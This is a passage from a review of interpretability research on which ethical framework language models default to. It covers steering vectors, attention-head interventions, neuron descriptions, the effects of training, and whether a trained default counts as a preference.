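If the vectors have equal length and cosine similarity $c$, the part that separates them, $d$, accounts for $(1-c)/2$ of each vector's squared length. The similarity was 0.85 to 0.90, so $d$ accounted for only 5% to 8%. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as the change in activations when the model was told to apply an ethical framework without naming one. Vectors for virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism also contained the shared part.

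Xu and Sun tried to reproduce the effect of an instruction by adding only the direction that separates the frameworks to the model's activations. At its natural size, the direction had about 10% of the instruction's effect, no more than a random direction. Scaling it up produced 25% to 40% of the effect before the answers lost accuracy or coherence. Copying the instructed model's activations at every layer into the last position of the neutral prompt reproduced its next-word probabilities, but at most 10% of the instruction's effect on the whole answer. Apparently the model keeps using the instruction's words as it writes, and no single position summarizes them.

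The test can detect a specific vector when there is one. The vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which have less in common, each moved answers towards its own tone. At twice their natural size, both passed the 1/12 threshold in all three models.

Three pairs of framework vectors also reached the threshold, two in OLMo and one in Llama. But in each OLMo pair, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian one lowered it more. The Llama pair reached the threshold at layer 26, and the neighbouring layers tested showed no such effect.

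These results imply that if steering a model toward care ethics makes it use care ethics more often, that does not by itself show that the model had a suppressed disposition to care. Suppose the tester adds a care-ethics vector and the number of neutral answers that use care ethics rises from 8 to 40. If a contractualist vector raised the same number to 38, the care-ethics vector would mostly have made the model argue from ethical theory in general. The tester would need both results before she could draw a conclusion about care in particular.

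The models may still represent each framework separately, even though the vectors failed, because their reasoning clearly differed when they were instructed to use different frameworks. The information may be spread over many positions, or take a form that adding a vector can't control. Larger models may also organize it differently.

In the purely behavioural test, "Answer as a care ethicist" also makes two requests, to use an ethical framework and to use care ethics in particular, so part of the rise from 8 to 92 could come from the first request. A third prompt, "Answer from within an ethical framework", would measure that part. If care ethics appeared in 30 answers to this prompt, the model would be choosing care ethics more often when it reasoned explicitly from a theory. If the count stayed at 8, nearly all of the rise would come from naming care ethics.

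### Control through selected attention heads

*Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) reports much finer control over the same two frameworks in three older chat models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Yi 1.5 6B. The method looks for attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between words, whose activations predict the answers to both deontological and utilitarian questions. These heads feed into units that process each word separately, and some of those units align with only one framework. Yuan and colleagues weakened the signal from the shared heads to the unwanted framework's units and left the rest of the model unchanged.

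The table gives the average probability of a utilitarian label, as against a deontological one, on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

| Model | No intervention | Deontological units suppressed | Utilitarian units suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna 7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 58% | 89% | 16% |

Five of the six interventions worked as intended. In the sixth, suppressing Vicuna's deontological units made it less utilitarian, which is the opposite of the intended effect, although the paper calls it a milder response.

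A second stage lets the user request a mixture, such as 70% utilitarian and 30% deontological. For each layer it edits, the method finds one direction per framework, $u$ and $d$, and makes the smallest change to the activations $h$ that satisfies

$$k\,(d-u)\cdot h = \log\frac{\alpha_D}{\alpha_U}$$

where $\alpha_U$ and $\alpha_D$ are the requested shares and $k$ is a scaling factor. An even mixture makes the right-hand side zero, so the activations favour neither direction. In Llama, the measured utilitarian share was within 5 percentage points of the request at all eleven settings. Vicuna was up to 14 points off, and needed an extra step to tell requests above 50% from requests below it.

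### Does the opening phrase explain the difference?

In the main experiments, the model had to justify every answer in one sentence beginning "From a [deontology or utilitarianism] perspective". The researchers measured the framework by the probability of each name after "From a", or by which name the finished answer contained. The results therefore measure which of the two names the model writes. The 62% for unmodified Llama comes from a forced choice between two theories, so care ethics could not appear.

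There is reason to think the phrase itself caused much of the effect. The method selected each framework's units by how well they lined up with the model's internal direction for the word "deontology" or "utilitarianism", so it was partly designed to affect those words. Once the model has written "From a utilitarian perspective", the phrase is part of the text it continues from, much like an instruction. The intervention would then only have to change one word, and the model could produce a matching reason through ordinary instruction-following. Xu and Sun's finding that naming a framework separates the two scores almost completely makes this plausible.

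Two further results suggest that the intervention changed more than which theory the model named. People read 100 answers from each of two models and judged that the reason matched the named framework in 81% of Llama's answers and 85% of Vicuna's. But they weren't asked whether the reason fit the other theory equally well, as it did in OLMo's answer about the cheating student. The researchers also dropped the phrase and had Llama choose between "Never violate individual rights or duties" and maximizing overall welfare. It chose welfare 73% of the time when they requested 70%, and 23% when they requested 30%. Neither option named a theory, so this result is better evidence that the method affects more than vocabulary. It still only shows which general principle the model chooses, and a model could endorse a principle without using it to reason about a case.

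The studies differ in more than the phrase. Yuan and colleagues edited many layers, used other models and built their directions from a contrast between the two frameworks, which keeps what the frameworks share from dominating. Xu and Sun tested a contrast of that kind at a single layer and got about a tenth of an instruction's effect, so the contrast alone probably doesn't explain Yuan and colleagues' stronger results. Yuan and colleagues don't report any free-text answers without the phrase. Running their intervention on such answers and scoring both frameworks with Xu and Sun's rubric would show how much the phrase contributes. For now, *Where Paths Split* is good evidence that researchers can control which theory a model names, but much weaker evidence that they can control how it reasons.

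### Neurons with ethical descriptions

The studies above all started from frameworks the researchers had chosen. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead recorded which of the model's neurons (its individual computing units) were unusually active on 54 moral prompts. They used Transluce, a platform with short AI-written descriptions of what each neuron responds to. They counted a neuron as ethical if its description contained a word such as "duty", "harm" or "fairness", and removed some false matches.

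About 5% of the recorded neurons were ethical by this rule, whether the prompt was a trolley problem, a policy question or a role-play. Their rank varied more, with the highest-ranked ethical neuron typically third in trolley problems and ninth in the other prompts. Moral vocabulary in the prompt doesn't explain the high ranks, because the first ethical neuron came 78th when the prompt asked the model to rank care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a concrete choice about harming someone matters more, but an ethical neuron also ranked second for a question about America's role in the world, which put nobody in particular at risk.

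The top eight neurons also varied with the setting of the story. Changing how the trolley was diverted, for example from a lever to a hypnotic trigger, tended to alter them more than changing who was on the tracks. If such differences affect the reasons a model gives, a default measured in a story set in a hospital may not hold in one set in a nursing home. The study can't show that the differences have this effect, because it didn't alter any neurons. The researchers also recorded the neurons and the verdicts in separate runs of the model, with one answer to each prompt.

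The larger limitation for the question of frameworks is that the word list puts "duty", "harm" and "compassion" in a single category, so a high-ranking ethical neuron could belong to any of the five frameworks or to none. A share of 5% also doesn't mean that ethics plays a small part, since a neuron that responds to medical errors could carry exactly the information needed for a good answer about the nurse. Dasdan and colleagues make this point too. Instead of counting, they propose a causal standard, under which the features that carry morally relevant information should be responsible for the model's conclusions, however those features are described.

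### What training adds

If a model can use a framework but rarely does, it may have learned the ability at one stage of training and the habit at another. Base models, which have been through only the first stage, can be used to check this. In the probing study's one base model, Gemma 3 4B, the best probes were right 80% to 90% of the time in all five sets of questions. The paper concludes that a model learns to distinguish the frameworks before any chat training. That is plausible, since the first stage includes a great deal of moral argument, but these probes, like the others, may be responding to templates rather than frameworks.

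Asking a base model directly can underestimate its capability, because it has not learned to answer questions helpfully. The low scores of prompted base models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* may therefore mean that the models lack the knowledge, or only that they lack the habit of answering. Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw out a model's own judgements without human-labelled answers. Neither a base model's score nor a probe's accuracy shows which framework the model would favour. Scoring the reasons it gives in free text would be a more direct test.

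Later training can change the default, as it did in *MoralReason*. To judge whether the new default reflects a preference, a tester needs to know how far the change spreads. The tester could fine-tune a model on care-ethics answers to hospital dilemmas, then give it neutral prompts about inheritance, neighbours and public spending. If the model applied care ethics to all of these topics, responded to changes in who depended on whom, and kept doing so when the prompts were reworded, this would begin to look like a general disposition. If it used care ethics only in hospital stories, the training would have taught it a habit limited to that setting.

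### What one developer says it intends

A developer's stated aims can suggest where a model's default ethical framework comes from. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company hopes to train into the model. It favours good judgement over fixed rules in most matters, and practical wisdom over moral theory. Anthropic wants Claude to remain uncertain among ethical views rather than commit to a single framework. But the constitution's standard of honesty is unusually strict and rules out even white lies.

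That combination would explain Claude's deontological results on Philosophy Bench without any general commitment to Kantian ethics. A model trained to be very honest and otherwise to use its judgement will look like a deontologist whenever a task calls for deception, but it might reason quite differently about the nurse's divided loyalties. If this explanation is right, Claude's deontological lean should shrink in dilemmas where nobody has to deceive anyone. A tester could check this by scoring dilemmas that call for deception separately from those that don't.

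However, the document's stated intent is weak evidence of what training achieved. Claude also learned from the text used in the first stage of training and from ratings of its answers, and either could have pushed it towards a framework that the document doesn't recommend.

### Whether a trained default can be a preference

Even if the developer instilled the default by rewarding answers that weigh consequences, it can still be a preference, because the definition used here does not depend on how a tendency arose. People get many of their moral preferences from parents, schools and religions, and these still count as preferences.

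One could object that the preference belongs to the developer, since the same base model would have favoured care ethics if the company had rewarded it. On this view, calling the default a preference also credits the model with a choice it never made, whereas a person raised to value loyalty can come to question that value and either keep it or give it up.

The first part of the objection wrongly assumes that a tendency belongs to whoever caused it. A developer may also get a default it never wanted, for example when raters happen to favour one style of argument, and that default can't express the developer's wishes. The second part is stronger, because training can give a model a habit of weighing consequences without ever considering care ethics as an alternative. Such a habit doesn't meet the definition of a preference, since the model isn't choosing between options. But whether a default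 is such a habit depends on how it works now, and knowing that it came from training doesn't settle the question.

The internal evidence doesn't yet settle whether the default shows preference or capability either. To identify a preference, researchers would have to show that the model represents a care-based answer to the nurse's question alongside a utilitarian one, and that something specific to the two frameworks decides between them. Xu and Sun's vectors mostly encoded a request to use some framework rather than a particular one, and the probes in the earlier study were sensitive to wording. For now, offering the model two finished answers and seeing which it sends tests selection more directly than anything researchers can read from its activations.
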